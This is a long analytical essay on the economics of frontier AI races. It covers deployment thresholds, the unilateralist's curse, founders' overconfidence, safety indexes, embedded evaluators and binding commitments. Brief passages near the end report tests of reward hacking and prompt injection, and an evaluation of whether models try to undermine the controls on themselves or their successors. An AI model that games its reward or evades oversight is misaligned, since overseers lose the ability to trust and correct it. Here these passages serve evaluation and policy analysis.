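A small extension to Tan's game shows how much depends on this. Let *q* be the probability that the rival deploys if the developer waits, and let the developer's payoff be 0 if nobody deploys. Waiting then has an expected cost of q(1 − π_rival)D, and the threshold for deploying becomes

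[I + (1 − π_self)D − q(1 − π_rival)D] / π_self.

The next table uses a π_self of 0.60 and a π_rival of 0.55.

| Chance that the rival deploys, *q* | Threshold if *D* = 100 | Threshold if *D* = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.3 | 0 |
| 90% | 15.8 | 15.0 |
| 80% | 23.3 | 30.0 |
| 50% | 45.8 | 75.0 |
| 0% | 83.3 | 150.0 |

The top row is Tan's case. In the bottom row, the developer has no competitors and weighs the full cost of catastrophe. A greater fear of catastrophe lowers the threshold only in the top two rows. In the other rows, it makes the developer wait for a larger prize.

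The two effects balance when q(1 − π_rival) equals 1 − π_self, where *q* is the probability that the rival deploys. Here the developer's own system would cause a catastrophe 40% of the time and the rival's would do so 45% of the time if deployed, so the balance point is a *q* of 89%. Fear is a reason to hurry only if the developer's own risk is below the total risk that would remain if it held back. A newcomer faces the same test when deciding whether to enter.

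Even these thresholds make hurrying look better than it is, because setting the payoff to 0 when nobody deploys leaves out what safety researchers would learn in the meantime and the chance of deploying a safer system later.

Tan agrees that if reliable monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time, a developer would again give the catastrophe its full weight. He adds that monitoring could have the opposite effect near the end of the race, when a follower that sees the leader about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. But in the model by Stafford and colleagues, a follower that is far behind or only moderately hostile holds back while it is behind. For such a rival, *q* is low, so a developer has little reason to preempt it.

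The rival's own reasoning can also lower *q*. Suppose both developers agree that one system is 60% safe and the other 55%, with *D* at 100. The premium is negative for the less safe developer, so it would rather follow than lead until *V* reaches 27.3. The careful developer prefers to lead once *V* is above 8.3, but it has no rival to preempt until *V* reaches 27.3, so it can use that time for safety work. It has less time, or none, if the less safe developer wrongly believes that it is the safer one.

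Tan's game also has only two players. He argues that the cancellation still holds with more, because *D* drops out of the comparison between any two of them. That is correct if all the systems are equally dangerous and somebody is certain to deploy at once. Extra rivals make the second condition more plausible. If each rival independently has a 30% chance of deploying this year, the chance that at least one does is 66% with three rivals, and it takes seven to pass 89%.

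With several rivals, the premium also depends on which one would deploy next. Suppose a developer at 60% has one rival that is equally safe and another at 50%. If the two rivals are equally likely to deploy next, the developer's average advantage is 5 points, and the premium is 5 when *D* is 100. If the equally safe rival is sure to be next, the premium is zero, however dangerous the other is. A founder who distrusts one particular company therefore has no reason to preempt the others.

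### A rival that can see you stop

If a developer waits, its rival may wait too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that advance at the same speed until they choose to stop for good. The danger comes from advancing the technology further, and a firm that stops keeps earning money from what it has already built. Each firm prefers to continue regardless of what the other does when the danger is low, but prefers to stop if the other stops too once the danger is high enough.

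If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop in time. A firm can stop first because it knows that its rival will then have no reason to continue, whereas in Tan's game a developer that holds back always loses to its rival. But if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the one that stops may fall far behind before the other reacts, and endless racing can become an equilibrium.

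Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that never stops racing. If the firms trust each other too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop at once or race until disaster. At high levels, endless racing between two rational firms becomes very unlikely.

This distrust differs from the kind in the saviour premium. A developer may think its rival's engineers are as good as its own but doubt that the rival would ever stop, or it may think the rival's methods are worse but expect it to stop if others do. Evidence about a rival's safety methods would ease only the worry about methods, while a visible pause would ease the doubt about stopping. Whether a larger danger makes developers hurry or hold back depends on the model. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a higher hazard favours pacing over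 racing.

### How much safety is a win worth?

Tan's developer chooses when to deploy, but not how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning. An older forum post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, derives a condition for the second choice.

In the post's model, each of two developers divides its resources between safety and capabilities. Let *f* be the first developer's chance of winning, s₁ the probability that its system is safe, and s₂ the same probability for its rival. A safe win of its own is worth *a*, a safe win by its rival is worth *b*, and a catastrophe is worth 0. Its expected payoff is

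f a s₁ + (1 − f) b s₂.

Moving some resources from safety to capabilities raises *f* and lowers s₁. Write α for *b*/*a*, the value of a rival's safe win relative to the developer's own, and β for s₂/s₁, the rival's safety relative to the developer's. For small changes, the move pays only if

(percentage fall in s₁) / (percentage rise in f) < 1 − αβ.

In the terms used earlier, α is 1 minus enmity. The table shows the largest percentage of its own safety that a developer would give up to raise its chance of winning by 1%. Both percentages are relative, so a 1% rise would take the chance of winning from 50% to 50.5%.

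| Rival's safety relative to the developer's, β | α = 0.2 | α = 0.95 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equally safe) | 0.80% | 0.05% | 0% |
| 0.92 (55% against 60%) | 0.82% | 0.13% | 0.08% |
| 0.5 (half as safe) | 0.90% | 0.53% | 0.50% |

A developer that thinks a rival's safe win is nearly as good as its own has little reason to cut corners unless it distrusts the rival's safety. Distrust makes little difference to a hostile developer (the α = 0.2 column) because such a developer already wants so much to win. If a friendly developer thinks its rival is safer than itself (β above 1, with α at 1), it should move resources from capabilities to safety, even though this makes it more likely to lose.

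Here, the more a developer fears catastrophe, the less safety it will give up to win, which is the opposite of the effect in Tan's game. If we leave out the cost of deployment, Tan's developer scores *V* for its own safe win, 0 for its rival's and −*D* for a catastrophe, so on the post's scale α is D/(V + D). With *V* at 50, α is 0.67 if *D* is 100 and 0.95 if *D* is 1,000. Against a rival with a β of 0.92, that increase in α cuts the fall in safety the developer will accept from 0.39% to 0.13%.

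The results differ because the developer in the post improves its chance of winning by making its own system more dangerous, whereas Tan's threshold compares two systems whose safety is already fixed. Tan's game fits a developer that has a finished system and a rival about to deploy, while the post's condition fits the years before that, when developers are still deciding how much safety work to do.

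The condition also assumes that a little extra effort raises the chance of winning only a little. If the slightest advantage decides the race, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer can win through a tiny reduction in safety, and even a mild preference for winning is enough to make it cut safety.

The post applies the condition to a reckless rival. The developer starts with much safer methods but a lower chance of winning. As it shifts resources to capabilities, its chance of winning rises steadily towards 50% and its safety falls steadily towards the rival's. The post's answer contained an algebraic mistake, which a reader corrected in the comments. If the developer doesn't mind who wins (α = 1), it should cut safety only if its chance of winning is below 25%, no matter how reckless the rival is.

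Suppose the developer's system is 60% safe, the rival's is 30% safe, and the developer has a 10% chance of winning. Total risk is 67%. If the developer cuts its safety to about 49%, its chance of winning rises to 25% and total risk falls to 65.3%, the lowest possible level. If it keeps cutting until its system is only as safe as the rival's, total risk rises to 70%. A careful outsider can therefore have a sound reason to give up some safety, but in this example even the best choice lowers total risk by less than two percentage points.

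## When every developer believes itself the careful one

In most of the examples so far, a developer that thinks it is safer than its rivals is right. But several developers in the same race think this about themselves. If four developers each believe they are the safest, at least three are wrong. Someone who knew only that all four believed this would give each, on average, at most a one-in-four chance of being right, so the belief alone gives a developer little evidence that it is the safest.

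A developer can justify entry without being the safest. In the illustrative model, its risk coefficient only has to be below the current total risk, which was 0.40 in the worked example. Several entrants can pass this test. In that example, a second entrant identical to the careful one would lower total risk again, from 37.5% to 36%. Founders can therefore each claim that their entry lowers total risk without contradicting one another, but they can all be mistaken.

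### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study groups in which everyone means well and any member can act alone. Each member estimates how much good an action would do and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. A harmful action will therefore happen if even one member overestimates its value by enough to think it beneficial.

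If each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly judging the action helpful, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With five would-be entrants and a 20% chance of error each, this is 67%. With ten, it is 89%.

Nobody in this calculation is selfish or biased towards acting. Bostrom and colleagues compare the problem with Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that the average opinion of a large group tends to be close to the truth when its members are right more often than not. Here, however, the most favourable opinion decides whether somebody acts, and that opinion moves further from the truth as the group grows.

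In their model, the outcome depends only on whether at least one person acts. Once someone has published a dangerous secret, a second publication does little extra harm. Entry into a race can be worse, because each new developer may speed the race up further. With five would-be entrants, there is a 26% chance that two or more enter by mistake.

Auctions have a similar problem. The bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win it and pay too much, so experienced bidders offer less than their estimate. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious well-meaning people should be when others could also act. In their example, the true value of the action varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so do the errors in people's estimates. If only one person can act, they should do so whenever their estimate is above zero. If two people can, each should act only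 if their estimate is above 0.54, and if four can, only if it is above 1.

This model assumes that the action is worth the same whoever takes it, which is only partly true of entering a race. Some things a founder has to judge are the same for every entrant, such as how fast safety research progresses or how strongly incumbents would react. The curse applies directly to these judgments, because the founder whose error most favours entry is the one who enters. How safe a founder's own system would be varies by founder, so that judgment needs a separate correction.

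### Correcting a self-estimate

Suppose the true coefficients of would-be entrants follow a bell curve with an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Each founder estimates their own coefficient, and the errors also have a standard deviation of 0.10. One founder estimates theirs at 0.35.

That estimate could come from a developer that really is at 0.35, or from a more ordinary one that has made an error in its own favour. Ordinary developers are more common, so the second explanation is more likely. When the true values and the errors vary equally, the best guess is halfway between the estimate and the average:

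(0.35 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.425.

This is above 0.40, so the founder should stay out. The founder expects entry to lower total risk by 1.25 percentage points at the entrant's usual finishing rate of 0.10, but should expect it to raise total risk by about 0.6 points. Only an estimate below 0.30 would justify entry.

Out of 100 such founders, about 24 would estimate a coefficient below 0.40, and only 11 of those would be right. If all of them corrected their estimates, about eight would enter, and five of those would actually have a coefficient below 0.40.

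The size of the correction depends on how much developers differ and how accurately they judge themselves. The table shows what a founder with an estimate of 0.35 should expect.

| Standard deviation of true coefficients | Standard deviation of errors | Coefficient to expect | Does entry lower total risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.38 | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.425 | No |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.47 | No |
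| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.47 | No |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.38 | Yes |

To reject the correction, a founder must therefore argue either that developers differ greatly in how dangerous they are, or that founders can measure their own danger well. Nobody has measured how much developers differ or how accurate founders' estimates are. The errors in those estimates may also not be symmetric. If the estimates are too low by 0.05 on average, a founder who estimates its own danger at 0.35 should expect it to be 0.45.

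A larger pool of candidates can reduce risk here. If only the most confident of five candidates enters, its self-estimate averages 0.34 and its true coefficient 0.42. With 20 candidates, the averages are 0.24 and 0.37, so the entrant is on average safe enough to lower total risk, although it is much more dangerous than it thinks. The larger pool helps because the candidates differ in how safe they are. When everyone is judging the same fact, as in the model of Bostrom and colleagues, a larger pool only makes a harmful action more likely.

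### Overconfidence without irrationality

Founders can also overrate themselves without vanity or careless reasoning. Eric Van den Steen's *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (2004) gives one explanation. People tend to overestimate the chances of the action they choose, because they choose the one they think most likely to succeed. They look overoptimistic to others, even if their estimates for all the available actions are right on average.

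Suppose there are three methods for making AI safe, and each has a 50% chance of working. Every developer estimates each method's chance of working, typically with an error of 10 percentage points, and adopts the one it rates highest. On average, it rates its own method at 58% and the other two at 46%. Two developers that adopt different methods will each think they are about 13 points safer than the other, even though they are equally safe. With ten methods, the gap grows to 17 points.

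A developer that treated its own opinions as noisy would correct them, as in the last section, and the gap would disappear. The people in Van den Steen's model don't do this because they start with different convictions about what works, and each person thinks their own are sound. Experience may not help them much either, because they tend to credit success to their own choices and blame failure on circumstances.

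This description seems plausible for researchers who leave one lab to found another. They often leave because they disagree about methods, so each lab ends up with the people who think most highly of its approach.

### What overconfidence does to effort

Whether an overconfident developer races harder depends on how strong it really is. In a standard contest model, a developer that spends *x* against a rival that spends *y* wins with probability kx / (kx + y), where *k* is the developer's strength relative to its rival's. The table shows the developer's most profitable spending when the prize is worth 100 and the rival spends 25.

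| Relative strength, *k* | Most profitable spending |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20.7 |
| 1 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 22.9 |
| 4 | 18.8 |

A developer that overestimates its strength by a factor of two spends the amount in the next row down. The weakest developer should stay out, but it enters and spends 20.7, expecting a profit of 8.6 but losing 3.6 on average. An evenly matched developer that thinks it is twice as strong as its rival spends slightly less. Gan's figures for the value of a month's head start follow a similar pattern, peaking for a lab with about a one-in-three chance of winning. Overconfidence about winning therefore tends to draw in weak entrants and make underdogs try harder, while favourites may try less hard.

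Overconfidence about safety pushes developers more consistently towards speed. Suppose two developers don't mind who wins, each has a system that is 60% safe, and each thinks the other's is only 55% safe. Each would give up a little safety for a better chance of winning. If both drop to 57%, neither gains an advantage, and total risk rises from 40% to 43%. In Tan's game, each would also put a saviour premium on deploying first, although neither has the safer system.

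### Why the disagreement lasts

The founders of these companies know one another's views, and some of them used to work together, so one might expect them to agree by now on who is the most careful. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem that makes this expectation precise. If two people reason perfectly from the same starting beliefs (priors), and their current probabilities are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

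In the earlier example, developer A estimates its own coefficient at 0.35. Suppose B estimates A's coefficient at 0.55, with the same typical error. After correcting towards the average of 0.50, A expects 0.425 and B expects 0.525. If they honestly share these corrected figures, each can work out the other's original estimate. Both then average the three numbers (0.50, 0.35 and 0.55), agree on 0.467, and conclude that A should stay out.

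Bostrom and colleagues doubt that this works in practice. People may start from different priors, as in Van den Steen's model, and it can be hard to make honest opinions common knowledge. If A and B are rivals, A also has reason to discount what B tells it, because B would like A to stay out whatever A's coefficient is.

Different priors do not fully excuse a founder who keeps disagreeing with rivals. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2006 that people can consistently hold different priors only if they disagree about where those priors came from. A founder would have to believe that whatever shaped their own outlook led toward the truth, while whatever shaped their rivals' did not. That may be true of a founder with unusual evidence, but each rival can make the same claim.

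Because disagreement can last, Bostrom and colleagues also propose rules for action that people can follow without changing their minds. One is to act only if you think a majority of those able to act would approve. A founder following it would ask whether most people capable of starting a frontier laboratory would want this one to exist.

The answer depends on who gets a vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the vote may tilt towards the enthusiasts if it leaves out people who could have built the ability to act but chose not to because they thought the action harmful. A poll of AI laboratory founders, for example, would leave out researchers who had the talent and contacts to start a laboratory but decided that the world would be better without it.

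*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects to such rules on historical grounds. It emphasises Bostrom and colleagues’ concession that following their principle in the past might not have improved the world. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among officials with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that past societies often discouraged independent action too strongly, which the curse may have partly offset.

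The reply seems stronger for AI than for leaks. Investors have put billions of dollars into new laboratories, so there is little sign of a general bias against starting one. The historical record also could not contain a case of unilateral action that killed everyone, the outcome at issue here.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues more narrowly that people are wrong to treat the curse as a flaw in agents as such. Bostrom and colleagues agree that someone who allows for the curse can avoid much of the harm, even without talking to anyone. A founder can therefore answer the argument by showing that they allowed for the curse and still passed the test, but the public statements that follow don't show this.

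### The founding statements

OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a non-profit. It argued that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. Its founders' private emails show that they saw Google as the alternative.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI about five years later. Amodei writes that they founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful developer could, through the "Race to the Top", greatly reduce the risk from other companies' models as well as its own.

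Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, launched xAI in July 2023. A few months earlier, he had argued that an AI built to understand the universe might be the best path to safety, because it would find humans too interesting to destroy. In June 2024, Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, announced Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues. They promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and said their business model would protect safety from short-term commercial pressure.

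Each of the four companies gives a different reason for considering itself the careful one: freedom from the need to make a profit, good practice, a curious AI, and freedom from product deadlines. This fits Van den Steen's account, in which each founder chooses the approach they rate most highly and so thinks the others have chosen worse ones.

Musk supported two of the four, first OpenAI and then, eight years later, xAI as a correction to it. So his first judgement was either wrong from the start or out of date by then. A founder in 2026 has to allow for both possibilities in their own judgement.

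These statements are weak evidence of what founders privately believe, because they also help to recruit staff and raise money. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's hires joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. The statements also come only from people who started a laboratory, which excludes anyone who decided against it because they thought it would make things worse. We would therefore expect founding statements to sound like this whether or not the founders were right.

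### How outsiders rank the companies

One of the founders may be right, and outsiders can partly check. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, mostly from public documents, and added survey answers from the five companies that replied. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F against absolute standards. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area and then averaged the areas.

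| Company | Overall grade | Score (A+ is 4.3) | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |

Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, ranked between Meta and xAI. DeepSeek and the French company Mistral ranked last. Safe Superintelligence is not in the index, which mainly covers companies that have released highly capable models.

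Anthropic came first overall and led five of the six areas, which gives its opinion of itself some outside support. Musk's second claim has much less support, because the index reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all set out to improve on what came before them, and OpenAI wanted to beat Google, the incumbent. The three average 1.86, slightly below Google DeepMind's 2.01. Rivals may have raised Google DeepMind's score by pushing it to improve, as Amodei's "Race to the Top" would predict, but the index cannot show whether they did.

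The ranking also changes quickly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh since the previous edition in winter 2025, while Meta has risen from sixth to fourth. A founder who correctly judged a rival careless one year might therefore be wrong about it the next.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that official accounts are true. It also cannot easily tell whether a company does little or only discloses little. Some of its indicators measure agreement or cooperation with the institute's aims, such as whether a company answered the institute's survey or endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be controlled.

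An index of this kind can rank companies, but a founder also needs to know how dangerous each one is. Anthropic could be safer than every other company and still have a coefficient above 0.40. The grades for existential safety, which cover preparation for extreme risks from future systems, are probably the closest match to risk as defined in the race models. The highest is a D+, and reviewers called the companies' efforts in this area "entirely inadequate". Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to the Race to the Top. He argues that if Anthropic's standard is itself far too low, pulling others up to it does not justify the racing that comes with it.

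The index also warns against relying on what companies say about themselves. It found that public reassurances from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial behavior or their conduct on legislation. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally.

Tests of the models themselves depend less on what companies disclose, but the ranking changes with the test. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes results from Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up. One test measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Another measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

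OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest reward-hacking rate, at 0.8%, compared with 4.1% for two Anthropic models and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two of Google's Gemini 4 models resisted prompt injection best. OpenAI and Google could each honestly claim to be the safest by citing the test its models did best on. Neither test measures how likely a future system is to cause a catastrophe.

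### What would count as a check

An outside assessment is useful to the extent that its errors are independent of the developer's. For example, the founder discussed earlier, who has a self-estimate of 0.35 but should expect 0.425, might also receive an outside assessment of 0.35.

| Outside assessment | Coefficient to expect |
|---|---|
| Repeats the founder's own estimate | 0.425 |
| Same typical error, half correlated with the founder's | 0.414 |
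| Same typical error, independent | 0.40 |
| Half the typical error, independent | 0.375 |

Even if an independent assessor agrees completely with the founder, the expected coefficient falls only to the level at which entry makes no difference. To justify entry, the assessor would have to be more accurate than the founder, or several independent assessors would have to agree.

How accurately outsiders can judge a company depends largely on their access, because they usually see only what it publishes. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

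Anthropic began in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models and should not own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic's first embedded team is six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

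METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. METR may then tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Otherwise, readers could not tell a censored report from an uncensored one. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier of access still need the company's permission to publish.

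Six researchers may be too few. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that banks get teams of examiners with decades of established procedure. He expects six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, which would leave much unreviewed. They could still find a serious problem, but if they reported none, that would be weaker evidence of safety.

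OpenAI's programme started in November and is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will look for such attempts in training, tests and OpenAI's own use of its models, and will examine whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests of how its models behave.

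Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carries the NPR report, adds that Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI responded that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

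Anthropic and OpenAI deserve some credit for letting in evaluators who may embarrass them. But finding out which company is safer would require the same evaluators to ask the same questions with the same access at each one. METR now works inside both, so it is well placed to make part of this comparison if OpenAI widens its access. xAI and Google have signed a voluntary White House accord that supports outside evaluation. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include embedded evaluators, which could put every developer under the same terms.

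Evaluators would also need to report how dangerous a company's systems are likely to be near the end of the race, which is much harder than checking whether the company follows its current procedures. Before the evaluation starts, the company could state which findings would convince it that it is no safer than its rivals. Otherwise it can explain away an unwelcome report as easily as its founders explained away their rivals' opinions.

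Embedded evaluators can inform a decision to stay in the race or leave it, but not the decision to enter, because a founder who has not yet built anything has no models, safety records or internal messages for them to inspect. The best available check on entry may be to ask several people who would not profit from the company, including some who think it should not exist, to estimate its coefficient independently before it raises any money.

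## Commitments and cautious public entrants

Rivals choose their own speed based on how fast they expect a developer to go, but they know even less about its intentions than outside evaluators do. A sincere promise to go slowly changes their expectations only if they believe the developer will keep it when speeding up would be to its advantage. A binding limit removes the option of speeding up, so rivals no longer have to judge the developer's character.

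Such a limit is useless against a rival that would go fast anyway, like B in the original two-developer table. But suppose both developers have an enmity of 0.2 instead of 0.8. Each then gets 81 points if both go slow and 63 if both go fast, and each does best by matching the other. If each fears that the other will go fast, both go fast, and total risk is 30%. If A first binds itself to go slow and B can see this, B goes slow too, and total risk is 10%.

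### Committing before the rival chooses

Economists call this a leader-follower game. The leader is the player that commits first, and it need not be ahead in the race.

Suppose the careful developer, A, has a risk coefficient of 0.30, its rival, B, has a coefficient of 0.60, and safety progress (σ) is 0.10 a year. If they choose their finishing rates at the same time, both settle at 0.10, and total risk is 30%. If A instead commits to a rate before B chooses, the result depends on how B responds. In this example, B changes its rate by half as much as A does, in the same direction if speeds are complements and in the opposite direction if they are substitutes.

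| A's committed rate | B's rate (complements) | Total risk | B's rate (substitutes) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.075 | 26.7% | 0.125 | 32.7% |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 30.0% | 0.100 | 30.0% |
| 0.15 | 0.125 | 32.0% | 0.075 | 27.7% |

If speeds are complements, A lowers total risk by committing to go slowly. If they are substitutes, the same commitment still lengthens the race but raises total risk, because B becomes much more likely to win. In that case, a careful developer should commit to going fast, which discourages B.

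B's response causes the whole change in the top row. If B had stayed at 0.10, A's slowdown would have left total risk at exactly 30%, because A's coefficient equals the total risk.

Good intentions cannot replace the commitment. If B believed A's promise and slowed to 0.075, A's best response would be 0.0875, assuming A reacts to B as B reacts to A. B can foresee this, so it would slow only to about 0.094, and A would then choose about 0.097. Repeating this reasoning brings both back to 0.10. A's best response already reflects its concern for safety, so that concern gives B no further reason to expect restraint.

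A's limit still brings part of the benefit if B only partly believes in it. If B thinks there is a 50% chance that A will keep to the limit, B slows to 0.0875, and total risk is 28.4% if A does keep to it.

Restraint also lowers A's chance of winning from 50% to 40% with complements and to 29% with substitutes. Investors who paid for an even chance may press A to drop the limit, so a limit that A's managers can lift will not convince B for long. Anthropic rewrote its pause policy in 2026, and any company can do the same if no outsider can enforce its policy.

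A contract with other firms is harder to rewrite. In their model of the windfall clause, Bova and colleagues find that firms gain most from joining when competition is most dangerous, because sharing the risk is most valuable then. They also find that a clause introduced well into the race can still leave both firms and society better off. The clause works by making winning less valuable, so nobody has to monitor how fast each firm goes.

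OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 was a weaker signal than either kind of commitment. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, which gave Meta some reason to expect a slower rival. But OpenAI described the slowdown as temporary, so Meta could also expect it to speed up again. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts the two companies in its headline, but Meta's speed then is weak evidence of how rivals respond to a binding limit.

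### A public project that puts safety first

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn study commitment by private firms and entry by a cautious public project. According to UChicago Harris, if one firm convincingly commits to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A government project designed for safety could have a similar effect by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private developers to be more careful.

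The abstract claims only that these measures "can improve welfare in some environments", and UChicago Harris writes that firms can "sometimes" benefit from committing. Neither source specifies the number of firms in those environments, how well funded they are or how slow the public project has to be. Welfare is also a broader measure than total risk, so a project that lowers the risk but delays a very valuable technology could reduce welfare.

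The condition for cutting corners in the forum post on incentive gradients suggests why private firms might become more careful. A firm gives up less safety to win if it expects the rival that would otherwise win to be safe and to share the benefits. Suppose a firm's system is 60% safe, and it faces an equally safe private rival whose safe win it values at 20% of its own. To raise its chance of winning by 1% at that rival's expense, the firm would give up 0.80% of its own safety. Now suppose the rival is a public project that is 90% safe and promises to share its technology, so the firm values the project's safe win at 50% of its own. For the same gain at the project's expense, the firm would give up only 0.25% of its safety.

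This works only if the project could win. If it has almost no chance, any increase in the firm's chance of winning comes almost entirely from private rivals, and the firm's incentives hardly change. But a project with a real chance of winning also shortens the race.

In the illustrative race, incumbents with a combined rate of 0.20 and a coefficient of 0.60 create a total risk of 40%. Adding a public project with a rate of 0.05 and a coefficient of 0.10 lowers this to 35.7% if the incumbents don't react, and to 34.2% if they slow down by 10%. If they treat the project as one more competitor and speed up by 37.5%, the benefit disappears. The project can tolerate nearly that much speed-up because it is so safe. If its coefficient were 0.30, a speed-up of 12.5% would cancel the benefit.

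A government may find it easier than a company to keep its project slow, since it does not need the project to make a profit. But a new government can change the project's orders, and a military rival abroad may not believe that a state would hold back a decisive technology and could respond with a fast project of its own. The project also needs staff, and hiring them mainly from the most careful private developer would weaken the competitor the government should most want to keep.

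Dziuda suggests combining policies that limit the number of competitors with support for those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities. A public project fits this approach better if it replaces or absorbs a private developer than if it becomes an additional competitor, which would increase the pressure for speed.

### When a well-meaning public firm lowers welfare

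*Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly* (De Fraja and Delbono, 1989) shows that a public firm competing with private firms in an ordinary market can produce less welfare by trying to maximise welfare than by trying to maximise profit.

In a small example that reproduces the result, the price is 10 minus total output, and each firm's cost is half the square of its own output, so each unit costs more to make than the last. Welfare is the value of the goods to buyers minus the cost of making them.

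| Private rivals | Public firm maximises profit | Public firm maximises welfare | Public firm maximises welfare and commits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.25 | 32.00 | 32.14 |
| 3 | 38.89 | 38.78 | 39.06 |
| 10 | 45.56 | 45.41 | 45.57 |

With three private rivals, a profit-maximising public firm makes 1.67 units, the same as each of the others. If it maximises welfare instead, it keeps producing until the price just covers the cost of its last unit, and makes 2.86. The private firms respond by cutting their output to 1.43 each. Buyers get more goods in total, but the public firm's last unit costs twice as much to make as a private firm's, and this waste outweighs the gain to buyers.

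The public firm does best if it commits to an output before the others choose. It then makes only 2.19 units, because it accounts for how much private production it would displace.

The waste in the market arises because the public firm makes private firms produce less when they already produce too little. This does not carry over to an AI race, where private firms usually go too fast and the purpose of the project is to slow them down.

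However, like private founders who enter for safety's sake, a public project can mistakenly treat rivals' choices as fixed. Suppose a government tells a public project with a coefficient of 0.30 to minimise total risk. If the project assumes the incumbents' speed is fixed, it will race, because it expects total risk to be 38.6% at a rate of 0.05 and 36% at 0.20. But if the incumbents add 0.075 to their combined rate for every 0.10 that the project adds, total risk is 40.6% at the lower rate and 41.5% at the higher one. Both are worse than the 40% without the project.

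### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

A founder can also commit in advance to leave the race. OpenAI's Charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, contains the best-known promise of this kind. In it, OpenAI expresses concern about a late race towards AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promises to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project comes close to building AGI first. The details depend on case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

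In a race between two developers, keeping such a promise could greatly reduce total risk. If the safer project has a coefficient of 0.30, the other developer has one of 0.60, and each has a finishing rate of 0.10, total risk is 30%.

| What the less safe developer does | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Keeps racing | 30% |
| Stops | 15% |
| Stops and doubles the safer project's speed | 20% |
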